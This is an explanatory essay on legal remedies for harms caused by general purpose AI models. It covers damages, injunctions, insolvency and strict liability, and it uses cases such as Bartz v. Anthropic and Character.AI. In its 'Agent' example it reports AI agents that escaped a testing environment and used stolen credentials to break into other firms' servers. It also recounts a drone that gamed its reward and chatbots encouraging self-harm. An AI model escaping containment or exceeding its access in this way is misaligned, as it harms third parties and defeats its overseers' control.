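# Remedies for harms caused by widely used general purpose AI models

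## What a remedy is and why general purpose models make the choice hard

A remedy is what a court or regulator orders once it has found someone responsible for a wrong, or what the parties agree to in a settlement. The most common remedy is damages, which is money paid to the people harmed. Another is an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A judge enforces an injunction by holding a party that disobeys it in contempt, which can bring fines or stricter terms.

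Courts may soon have to choose remedies against the makers of general purpose AI models. Developers train these models, also known as foundation models, on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks. Well-known examples are the GPT models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Other firms, called deployers, build such models into their own products. Authors, bereaved parents and state governments have sued developers, and the number of suits is growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 complaints against OpenAI from two days in October 2026.

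### Responsibility and remedy

What remedy should follow is a separate question from whether a developer did wrong. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) puts it from the winner's side: "What do I get when I win?"

The law has not settled who is responsible when a model causes harm. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a book chapter on American law, lists several obstacles to liability and regulation. Many statutes require proof of knowledge or intent, and evidence is hard to gather. Constitutional protection of speech may cover what a model writes, and companies can challenge an agency's authority over AI. Responsibility is especially disputed for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) quotes lawyers who lean different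 ways on agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks it will be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. Under a California law signed in 2025, a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, as Lotz (2026) noted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

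The law professor Christina Lee (2025) observes in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that scholars have written much less about what happens after a developer loses a case than about preventing harm beforehand. New AI statutes mostly require firms to assess and reduce risks in advance, and most have few provisions for what happens after the harm. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework to help fill this gap for chatbots and social media. The framework draws on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

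### What a remedy is for

The four main aims of remedies are to compensate, to stop continuing harm, to take away gains and to deter. Compensation is the most familiar. For example, a driver who hits a pedestrian pays the medical bills, and the payment should leave the pedestrian as well off as if the accident had not happened.

A court can also try to stop a harm that is continuing or seems likely to recur, usually by injunction. Most injunctions forbid the defendant to do something, but some require the defendant to act. In a few fields, such as prisons and schools, judges have used injunctions to reorganise whole institutions.

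Taking away gains, which lawyers call disgorgement, is a separate aim because the wrongdoer's profit and the victim's loss can differ. Lee gives the example of an embezzler who takes $100,000 from an employer and buys property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property, even though it lost only $100,000. Some orders to destroy a model rest on the same reasoning. If a firm took data unlawfully and trained a model on it, the model is arguably a profit from the taking.

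Deterrence is meant to influence the future conduct of the defendant and others, and courts sometimes raise damages above the actual loss for this purpose. People disagree about what deterrence should accomplish. Lemley and Casey use the example of a fine for running a red light. On one view, the law forbids running the light, and the fine is a second-best substitute for stopping every driver who tries. On the other, the fine is a price that a driver in a hurry may choose to pay. A developer that treats damages as a cost of doing business has adopted the second view, even if the court intended to forbid the conduct.

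One order rarely serves all four aims. An injunction doesn't help people who have already been hurt. Disgorgement can give a plaintiff more than they lost. Full compensation deters little if few victims sue. AI adds a further complication because a penalty can influence only the people at the developer, who must then find a way to change what the model does. Lemley and Casey point out that those people may not have acted wrongfully.

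### How a model comes to be, and where an order can act

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the life of a generative model into eight stages. That life begins with works such as books and pictures. Someone converts these into digital files, and someone, often a different firm, gathers the files into a training dataset. At this stage, a court can order a firm to delete files or stop collecting them.

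A language model is then trained to predict the next token, a chunk of text usually shorter than a word. A program repeatedly runs the model on the dataset and adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which Lee calculates is about as much text as 14 million copies of the King James Bible.

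A developer can delete every training file and the finished model will work exactly as before, so an order to delete the data does not change the model. The weights also do not store the files in readable form. Where a training text contained the name "Mia Müller", the model holds numerical relationships among fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Yet some models can reproduce passages from their training data almost word for word. Lawyers can therefore argue with some merit either that a model is a new object or that it still contains the texts it was trained on.

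The developer then adjusts this base model. In fine-tuning, it trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular subject or style of answering. In what Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann call alignment, people rate the model's answers and the developer uses the ratings to change how the model behaves, before and after release. These adjustments account for a growing share of the improvement in models, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A court could order more of them without requiring the developer to train a new model from scratch.

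A model's weights do nothing until someone deploys them, which means putting them inside software that people can use. That software can include an output filter, which blocks certain requests or answers without changing the weights. It can also check users' ages or log conversations. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of any one does less damage. A judge who wants to stop a particular harm could direct an order at the dataset, the weights, the fine-tuning or the surrounding software, and the cost of the order would vary greatly depending on the target.

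### Why ordinary remedies strain

More than a billion people use AI, and a popular model serves its lawful users and its harmful ones with the same weights. Taking the model out of service therefore affects all of them, as well as firms that may not know they depend on it. Lee describes a shop whose security camera sends pictures to one company's face-detecting service. That service passes any face it finds to another company's matching service, which may trigger an alert from a third system. Unrelated businesses can rely on the same cloud-hosted model, so they are all affected if it goes offline.

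The same chain makes it hard to say who should obey an order. Teichmann, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes between the provider of the foundation model, the firms that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into a product and those that deploy the product. Each of them may have contributed to a dangerous answer, and so may the user who typed the request. The developer may be unable to see what a deployer has changed, and the deployer usually cannot alter the original weights.

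An error that costs each person a few dollars is hardly worth a complaint, but across millions of people the total loss can exceed the damages in a serious injury case.

A model's behaviour is also probabilistic, so it can answer the same question well many times and badly once. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of a million, and people hold a billion conversations with it every week, it will give a thousand dangerous replies a week even though it would pass most tests. An injunction against "encouraging self-harm" would put the developer in breach at once unless the judge specified a tolerable rate, which judges would be reluctant to do.

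Turning a court's words into a model's behaviour is hard in any case, because even a simple goal can produce the opposite of what was intended. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who rewarded a drone for flying towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in, so the drone's algorithm learned that leaving the circle was a good way to reach the middle.

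A model's behaviour also changes with each version. The state attorneys general suing OpenAI accuse it of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. A developer may have replaced a model by the time a court rules on its behaviour, so an order that names the old version could be obsolete on the day the court issues it.

Developers cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, and people modify them and pass them on. A manufacturer recalling a product can at least write to the shops that stocked it, but the developer of an open-weight model has no complete list of who holds copies and no way to make them delete anything.

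### Five example cases

Five cases will serve to test each remedy. All are simplified, though most have close relatives in pending litigation.

In Books, a developer has trained a model on pirated copies of books. RightsTech's *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (2024), which summarizes an essay by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson, describes what claimants have sought in similar cases. Nearly all asked for damages and the developer's profits. Some also asked the court to order the model destroyed or to set up a regime overseeing how the system operates.

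In Self-harm, a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group, announced a suit in October against OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old. Other families' suits are already before a court in San Francisco (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

In the Images example, users get a model to make sexual images of real people who did not consent. In the Small error example, a model gives a wrong answer, perhaps about a tax form, that costs 20 million users $5 each, or $100 million in total. The states' complaints against OpenAI mention poor tax advice, among much more serious allegations.

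In Agent, an AI agent breaks into another firm's computers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its systems had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in search of information it needed for a task. Tucker reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed break-ins by their own models.

Lee separates wrongs in making a model from wrongs in using it. Collecting training data unlawfully is a wrong in making, even if the model never hurts anybody. A wrong in using lies in what the model does, whether or not its training data was collected lawfully. An order that addresses one kind of wrong can fail to address the other. For example, ordering a developer to delete a pirated library would not protect a teenager whom the model puts at risk.

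| Case | Where the wrong lies | Over or continuing | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Making | The copying is over; the model is still in use | Many authors, each identifiable |
| Self-harm | Using | Over for this teenager; could recur with others | One family, very heavily |
| Images | Using | Continuing, as images spread and users make more | Many people, each seriously |
| Small error | Using | Over once the answer is right; could return in a new version | 20 million people, very lightly |
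| Agent | Using | The break-in is over; another is possible | One firm, heavily |

Some of these entries are less clear-cut than they look in the table. A mother who sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death alleged wrongs of both kinds, claiming that the company had used his personal data to train its product and that the chatbot was dangerous in use. The agent entry is also hard to classify because the Hugging Face break-in happened during the developer's own testing, so the "use" was part of development. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued over the break-in, challenges those testing practices. According to Lotz, the group alleges that OpenAI disabled cyber guardrails for its agents and set them tasks they could not solve as intended.

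In Images and Agent, the victims may never have used the model or accepted its terms of service, and they cannot protect themselves by switching to a competitor.

### Who can order what

Courts have the widest choice of remedies. They can award damages, order defendants to give up profits and issue injunctions, but only when someone with a legal claim asks, and within the limits of that claim.

In the United States, state attorneys general often ask courts for remedies. They sue under consumer protection and privacy laws on behalf of the public, so they don't have to wait for an injured person to come forward. Their requests can be sweeping. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. He argues that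 the company cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Attorneys general can also settle, and a multistate settlement in August 2026 binds Meta to new protections for young users of Facebook and Instagram. Florida and the eight states that sued in October now have similar claims against OpenAI before nine state courts, which might order different remedies.

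The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, has obtained orders to delete models, almost always through settlements. Lee notes that some commentators doubt it could impose such an order on a company that refused to settle.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can act without going to court first. National authorities can require a firm to withdraw or recall an AI system that breaks the rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general purpose models. It can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that does not comply.

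## Damages, and the harms that money does not reach

American courts usually begin with compensatory damages, which cover the claimant's actual loss. In the Agent case, that loss is fairly easy to work out. The firm whose computers the agent entered can add up what it paid engineers to investigate, what it spent replacing stolen credentials and what it lost while its servers were down.

Damages for self-harm are much harder to calculate, because medical bills can be added up but a child's life has no price. Courts still put figures on such losses, under rules that differ between states. California, where several families are suing OpenAI, lets parents recover for the loss of a child's love and companionship but not for their own grief. When someone uses a model to make humiliating images of a person, a court can award the victim money for humiliation and lost work, but the money doesn't take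 the pictures out of circulation or stop other users from making more.

Where losses are hard to prove, a legislature can set statutory damages, which a claimant receives without showing any loss. American copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Under this rule, an author in the Books case who can't identify a lost sale could still receive damages.

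A jury can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct, usually malice or reckless disregard for others. A court can also order disgorgement of profits. This remedy suits cases where a developer made a lot of money using data whose owners lost very little, but someone has to work out how much of the money came from that data.

### When few victims claim

In the Small error case, few of the 20 million users will fill in a form to recover $5. If 1% do, the developer pays 200,000 claimants $5 each, or $1 million in total. A developer that looked only at its legal bill would then not spend $2 million to prevent an error that costs its users $100 million.

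Economists would correct this by dividing each claimant's loss by the share of victims who recover. Here that is $5 divided by 0.01, or $500. The same 200,000 claimants then collect $100 million, which is the full cost of the developer's error. The formula also works when victims fail to recover for other reasons, such as never learning that a model caused their loss. But it requires an accurate estimate of the share who recover. If the court assumes 1% and 2% claim, the developer pays $200 million, twice the harm.

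American judges have occasionally reasoned this way when reviewing punitive damages. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), a motel knowingly rented out rooms infested with bedbugs. The jury awarded each of two guests $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld the award, partly because a motel that often escapes detection should pay more when it is caught, and partly because a small award would not have made the suit worth bringing.

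The Small error claimants would struggle to get the same treatment. An honest mistake about a tax form is neither malicious nor reckless, so a jury could not award punitive damages, however few users claimed. Even if the developer had known of the error and ignored it, the Constitution limits the sum. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The multiplier would require a ratio of 99 to 1. At 9 to 1, each claimant would get $50 and the developer would pay $10 million, a tenth of the harm. The court has allowed for higher ratios where a serious wrong causes a small loss or is hard to detect. But it ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and charging the developer for harm to the 19.8 million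 users who never claimed looks very much like that.

Legislatures have more freedom. American antitrust law, for example, triples damages automatically. Statutes can also set fixed sums, but these can far exceed the loss. Federal law sets damages of $500 for certain unwanted telephone calls. If a statute gave that amount to every user in the Small error case, the developer would owe $10 billion for a $100 million loss. A state can also seek civil fines, which don't depend on how many victims come forward.

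The usual American way to handle small, widespread losses is the class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Those people are included unless they opt out, so the court can measure the loss across all 20 million users without a multiplier. However, terms of service often require users to settle disputes individually in private arbitration. The Supreme Court enforced such a term in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. A developer with similar terms could probably keep the Small error case out of court, but it could not use them to block lawsuits by victims in Images or Agent who never agreed to them.

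### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment so far over AI training came from a class action that the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought in 2024 against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The remaining claim was about how the company got its copies.

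That left Anthropic facing statutory damages. The class covered more than 482,000 books, so the minimum award would have been about $360 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement about $72 billion. The company settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, which is four times the statutory minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum.

The Associated Press reported that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books. This rate is unsurprisingly higher than the 1% in the Small error example, since $3,000 justifies some paperwork and claimants could look up their books in an official list. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that claims in many class actions do not use up the fund, and that the excess may go to charity. Under this settlement, none of the money returns to Anthropic.

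Some authors lost out because only books with a timely copyright registration were included. Writer Beware quotes one writer who lost payment on three books because a publisher had not registered them, and who was annoyed that the same publisher would take half the money for two others.

The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with its copies of them. It does not require the company to delete or retrain any Claude model. The authors gave up claims over past copying but kept any claims over what the models write, so an author could still sue if Claude reproduced a book.

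Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors on July 20, 2026, the Authors Guild reported. She awarded the authors' lawyers roughly $101.5 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The lawyers' *Status Report* (2026) records that no class member or objector appealed in time. Two law firms that the judge left out of the fee award are appealing, but over their fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

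Authors are receiving the money in instalments. The *Status Report* allots about $2,203.56 to each work from the money already in the fund. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website lists the first payments for the week of November 23, 2026, and puts them at about 70% of each work's total, which implies a total of a little over $3,100. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment of $450 million plus interest, due in September 2027.

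The settlement gives developers a strong reason to buy the books they train on, but almost no reason to train on fewer of them. Anthropic could have bought most of the books in the settlement for a few dollars or tens of dollars each, far less than the $3,000 a copy it agreed to pay, and Alsup had ruled that buying printed books and scanning them for training was lawful. Three days before the parties announced the settlement, Anthropic said it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The whole settlement was less than 1% of that valuation, and a developer might well pay that much for a leading model.

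### Proving what the model caused

The Bartz plaintiffs could sue as a class because Anthropic had done the same thing to all of them. Claims about what a model says to its users are harder to combine.

When one model replaces thousands of human advisers, a single fault can harm many people, which should help victims sue together. But a chatbot also fits its answers to each person, so their claims may differ. If a tax agency prints a wrong figure in a leaflet, every reader sees the same mistake. In the Small error case, 20 million people asked in their own words. Some may have got the wrong figure with a warning attached, and others may have checked it elsewhere or ignored it. The developer's lawyers would use these differences to oppose a class action for damages, which an American court generally allows only if the questions the members share outweigh those that differ.

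Causation is an obstacle even for a single claimant, who in most civil cases must show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the harm. In the Self-harm case, the developer will point to other possible causes in the teenager's life, such as a history of depression or trouble at school. Conversation logs can help a family more than most evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote and when, but they don't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

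Evidence can show that a chatbot harmed some people in a group without showing which ones. Suppose doctors would expect 100 hospital admissions for self-injury in a year among the teenagers who use a chatbot heavily, and there are 130. If nothing else explains the difference, the chatbot caused about 30 of them. The chance that it caused any particular teenager's admission is 30 in 130, or 23%. If the teenagers sue separately with no other evidence, all of them should lose, and the developer pays nothing for the 30 injuries. If there were 250 admissions, the chance for each would be 60%. All 250 teenagers could win, and the developer would pay for 100 injuries it did not cause.

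A court that treated the teenagers as a group could make the developer pay for 30 injuries and divide the money among the 130 claimants. This would give developers the right incentive to prevent harm, but most of the money would go to people the chatbot did not hurt. American courts have often been reluctant to decide class actions on this kind of statistical evidence.

Disgorgement in the Books case has the same structure. Removing one novel from a training set of trillions of words would probably change neither the model nor its revenue, so the novelist can't show that the developer profited from that book. Removing every book might make the model noticeably worse, in which case the authors together could have a good claim to some of the profits, even though no single author does.

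Legislatures can make these claims easier to combine. One way is to make the developer liable instead of the deployer or the user. Everyone harmed can then challenge the same decision, such as releasing the model without a particular test, even if the harm reached them through different products. Another is to penalize the use of an unlawful tool without requiring proof of what resulted. The first approach may make the developer pay for harm that a deployer was better placed to prevent, and the second may let people who lost nothing collect money.

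### Character.AI and developers that cannot pay

A claimant who can prove everything still needs a defendant with enough money to pay damages. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, illustrates the risk that a defendant can't pay, though lawsuits were not the main reason it failed.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that one of its chatbots drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Other families later sued, and several of them also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on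 undisclosed terms, and the court dismissed hers in October. No jury valued any of these losses, so the cases offer little guidance on what another family might recover.

Kentucky's attorney general also sued in January 2026. According to Jones, the state alleges that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used what minors disclosed to improve its model, and concealed that use.

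Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Accounts of Character.AI's bankruptcy attribute it mainly to operational causes rather than to the families' suits. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's statement to the court that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Computing alone thus cost nearly twice its best month's revenue in 2025, before it paid any staff or lawyers. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy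 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company described legal costs as a contributing cause, but its business as unsustainable even without them.

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. A state can usually continue a suit that enforces its consumer protection laws, as Kentucky's does, but it can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. People with injury claims are normally unsecured creditors, who share what is left after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid.

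Character.ai may have little money left to pay damages. On December 2 the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that it had chosen two buyers. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition would take over the service and its models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two sales would bring in less than $45 million in cash, less than the company owed when it filed for bankruptcy. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for December 7 and 8.

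A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the assets free of most claims against the old owner. The chatbots can therefore keep running under a new company while people they have already harmed divide what remains of the old one. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) noted that Smirks and Pangs was formed the day before Character Technologies picked it as the opening bidder. The seller tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and that the backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors.

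The sale also threatened a new harm. Hong reports that the assets on offer included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and that 42 attorneys general objected. At the states' urging, the court had already ordered the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises it on how a sale would affect users' privacy (Nguyen 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The US Trustee, an official who oversees bankruptcies, chose Lucy L. Thomson. The company now says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to Smirks and Pangs. Damages could hardly have achieved this, because the harm had not yet happened and the company could not have paid for it.

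Insolvency weakens deterrence as well as compensation. A company with $50 million in assets has no more financial reason to avoid causing $5 billion of harm than $50 million, because it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance is one response, since an insurer has its own money at stake and can charge careless developers more. Insurance helps less with disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

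### Whether liability makes developers careful

Even when a developer can pay damages, lawyers disagree about when it should have to and how the prospect of paying would affect its behaviour.

Under negligence, a developer pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. Supporters of strict liability argue that victims can rarely show what a careful developer would have done, because the field has few settled standards and most of the evidence is inside the company. They add that even a careful developer creates some risk by releasing a model to a billion people, and that negligence leaves this risk with the victims. Gabriel Weil would also impose punitive damages on developers that ran a risk of catastrophe, so that they pay something for disasters nobody could compensate afterwards.

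In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence, arguing that it takes better account than strict liability does of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Suppose a model would produce $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer can capture $1 billion, and would cause $2 billion in harm. Society would be better off with the model, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 billion by releasing it and so would not release it. Under negligence, the developer could release it as long as it took proper care.

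He would also change negligence law in two ways. First, courts would compensate economic or emotional injury when a model acts much like a person committing a serious wrong. Second, they would let a victim reach the jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely resembling a crime or is clearly less safe than people could legitimately expect. The second change would help the firm in the Agent case, because breaking into someone's computers is a crime when a person does it. Neither change would obviously help the users in Small error, who lost money to an ordinary mistake.

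Ramakrishnan expects the threat of damages to discourage developers from investigating risks and from telling others about them, and calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and society relies on them to find out what could go wrong. But if a developer tests for a danger, finds it and releases the model anyway, the test report will be the best evidence against it in court, whereas a developer that never ran the test will have no such report.

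Liability may discourage developers from testing their models, because the results can be used against them, but it also gives them reasons to test. A developer that doesn't test will be surprised more often and will pay for the accidents. A court can also treat the failure to test as negligent in itself, although a victim would need to show which test a careful company would have run, and that is difficult for a danger nobody has studied. Strict liability slightly reduces the incentive to avoid testing, because the victim no longer has to prove what the developer knew. But a damning report would still make causation easier to prove and punitive damages more likely.

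Lawmakers have dealt with versions of this problem before. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because defendants might otherwise put off repairs. A 2005 federal law keeps many of the reports that hospitals make to patient safety organisations out of lawsuits. Similar protection for AI safety tests would remove some of the reason to avoid them, but it would also take evidence away from victims. Ramakrishnan prefers regulation in advance, in which government bodies or neutral experts ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. His objection is strongest for new dangers that only the developer can discover, and much weaker in a case like Bartz, where the company needed little if any research to know that it was downloading from pirate libraries.

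### Strict liability for software in the EU

The EU has chosen strict liability for some of these harms. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Manufacturers can't use their terms of service to escape liability. They can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if they still control the software through updates, which suits models that developers keep changing.

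The directive compensates people only for death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to their mental health, and damage to private property and data. That covers much of the Self-harm case, but in the Images case it would help only victims with a medically recognised psychological injury. The users in the Small error case cannot claim because their loss was purely financial, and the firm in the Agent case cannot because only natural persons can claim. Copyright law governs the Books case. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, so the publisher of some open-weight models may owe nothing, though a company that builds such a model into a commercial product can still be liable.

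It is also unclear how far the directive covers what a chatbot tells people. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the information and not in the paper itself. The new directive still excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer will argue that its chatbot's bad advice is like the column, and a claimant will answer that the software producing the advice is defective.

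Claimants get considerable help with evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. These rules make it less useful to hide a bad test result, but they do not require a developer to run the test, because the duty to disclose covers only existing evidence.

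## Court orders to change what a model does

Paying damages does not require a developer to change its model, so a plaintiff who wants the model to behave differently must ask for an injunction. A court issues a permanent injunction at the end of a case, after finding the defendant liable. Near the start of a case, it can issue a preliminary injunction, which many state courts call a temporary injunction, to prevent harm while the case continues. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order, which lasts until the court can hold a proper hearing.

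### What a plaintiff must show

Winning a lawsuit does not entitle a plaintiff to an injunction in the United States. The Supreme Court made this clear in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), after a small company won a patent verdict against the auction site eBay. An appeals court had held that patent owners who win should nearly always get an injunction. The Supreme Court rejected that shortcut and required a plaintiff to show four things:

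1. The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Damages cannot adequately compensate for it.
3. An order is fair, given the hardship it would cause the defendant and the hardship the plaintiff would suffer without it.
4. An order would not harm the public interest.

A victim in the Images case can easily satisfy the first two requirements, because money doesn't undo the humiliation. The users in the Small error case probably can't, because a $5 refund would compensate them fully. They could argue that a refund is an inadequate remedy in practice if hardly anyone claims it.

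In the Self-harm case, parents whose son has died face an objection if they seek an injunction in federal court, because the chatbot cannot hurt him again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court let a man whom police had put in a chokehold pursue damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. A teenager who survived and still uses the chatbot is better placed to seek an injunction, as is an attorney general suing for the public.

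The last two requirements depend heavily on what the plaintiff asks for. Making a model refuse one kind of request places little burden on its developer and users, while switching off a popular model would burden them a great deal.

The test for a preliminary injunction, which a court can grant before the plaintiff has won, is similar. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted the Navy to limit its use of sonar off California because the noise can injure whales. The Supreme Court required them to show that they were likely to win, that irreparable harm was likely before the case ended, that the balance of hardships favoured them and that an order would serve the public interest. A possibility of harm was not enough, which makes the standard demanding for anyone who fears a future catastrophe.

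If a plaintiff passes these tests, the order must still satisfy Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d). The judge must give reasons, state the terms specifically and describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do, without relying on the complaint or another document for that description. An order to "make the chatbot safe" would fail this rule. A defendant that breaches an order risks contempt, so it should be able to tell from the order alone what would breach it.

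Rule 65(d) also makes an injunction binding only on the defendant, its employees and lawyers, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It does not bind a stranger who downloaded an open-weight model years ago and runs it alone.

### Three ways to word an order

A judge can forbid a result, prescribe a method or set a permitted rate of failure.

An order that forbids a result leaves the engineering to the developer, which understands its model better than the judge does. In the Images case, the order might forbid the developer to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. A court can usually recognise a breach of such an order. But the model can't tell who has consented, so in practice the developer would have to refuse nearly all sexual images based on photographs. An order not to encourage minors to harm themselves is much harder to apply, because a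 reply that sounded sympathetic in the middle of a long conversation may look like encouragement afterwards.

Contempt law makes some allowance for occasional failures that no developer can rule out. In federal court, the plaintiff must prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence, and many judges excuse a defendant that took all reasonable steps and substantially complied. This protects a careful developer, but it leaves the question of which steps are reasonable until after someone has been hurt.

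A court order that prescribes a method, rather than a result, is easier to enforce but may not prevent the harm. The court might tell the developer to run a particular filter on uploaded photographs, or to show a crisis line and alert a parent when a teenager mentions suicide. An inspector can check whether the developer has done this, but the developer has still complied even if users find a way round the filter a week later. The judge may also choose a bad method. An order to end every conversation in which a teenager mentions suicide would be easy to enforce, but it might leave some teenagers alone when they most need help.

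Because no model is perfect, a court order could permit a certain rate of harmful replies. Suppose 100,000 minors each have one conversation about suicide with a chatbot every week, and the order permits one harmful reply per 10,000 such conversations. The chatbot could then give harmful replies to ten of them a week without the developer breaching the order. Regulators accept this kind of reasoning for pollutants in drinking water, but a judge facing a bereaved family might find it very hard to sign such an order. Someone would also need a trustworthy way to measure the rate.

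Failure rates suit the Images case less well because users there are trying to make the model fail. If a filter misses one attempt in 1,000, a user who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one image (1 − 0.999^1000). They can then copy it without using the model again. A low failure rate per attempt would therefore do little to protect a person from a user determined to humiliate them.

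### Song lyrics in California and Munich

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers accused Anthropic of training Claude on their lyrics and letting it reproduce them. They asked for a preliminary injunction on both points, but the parties settled the question of outputs by agreement. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, apply them to new models, and investigate any failures the publishers reported. The agreement was essentially an order prescribing a method and a complaints procedure, but written by the parties themselves.

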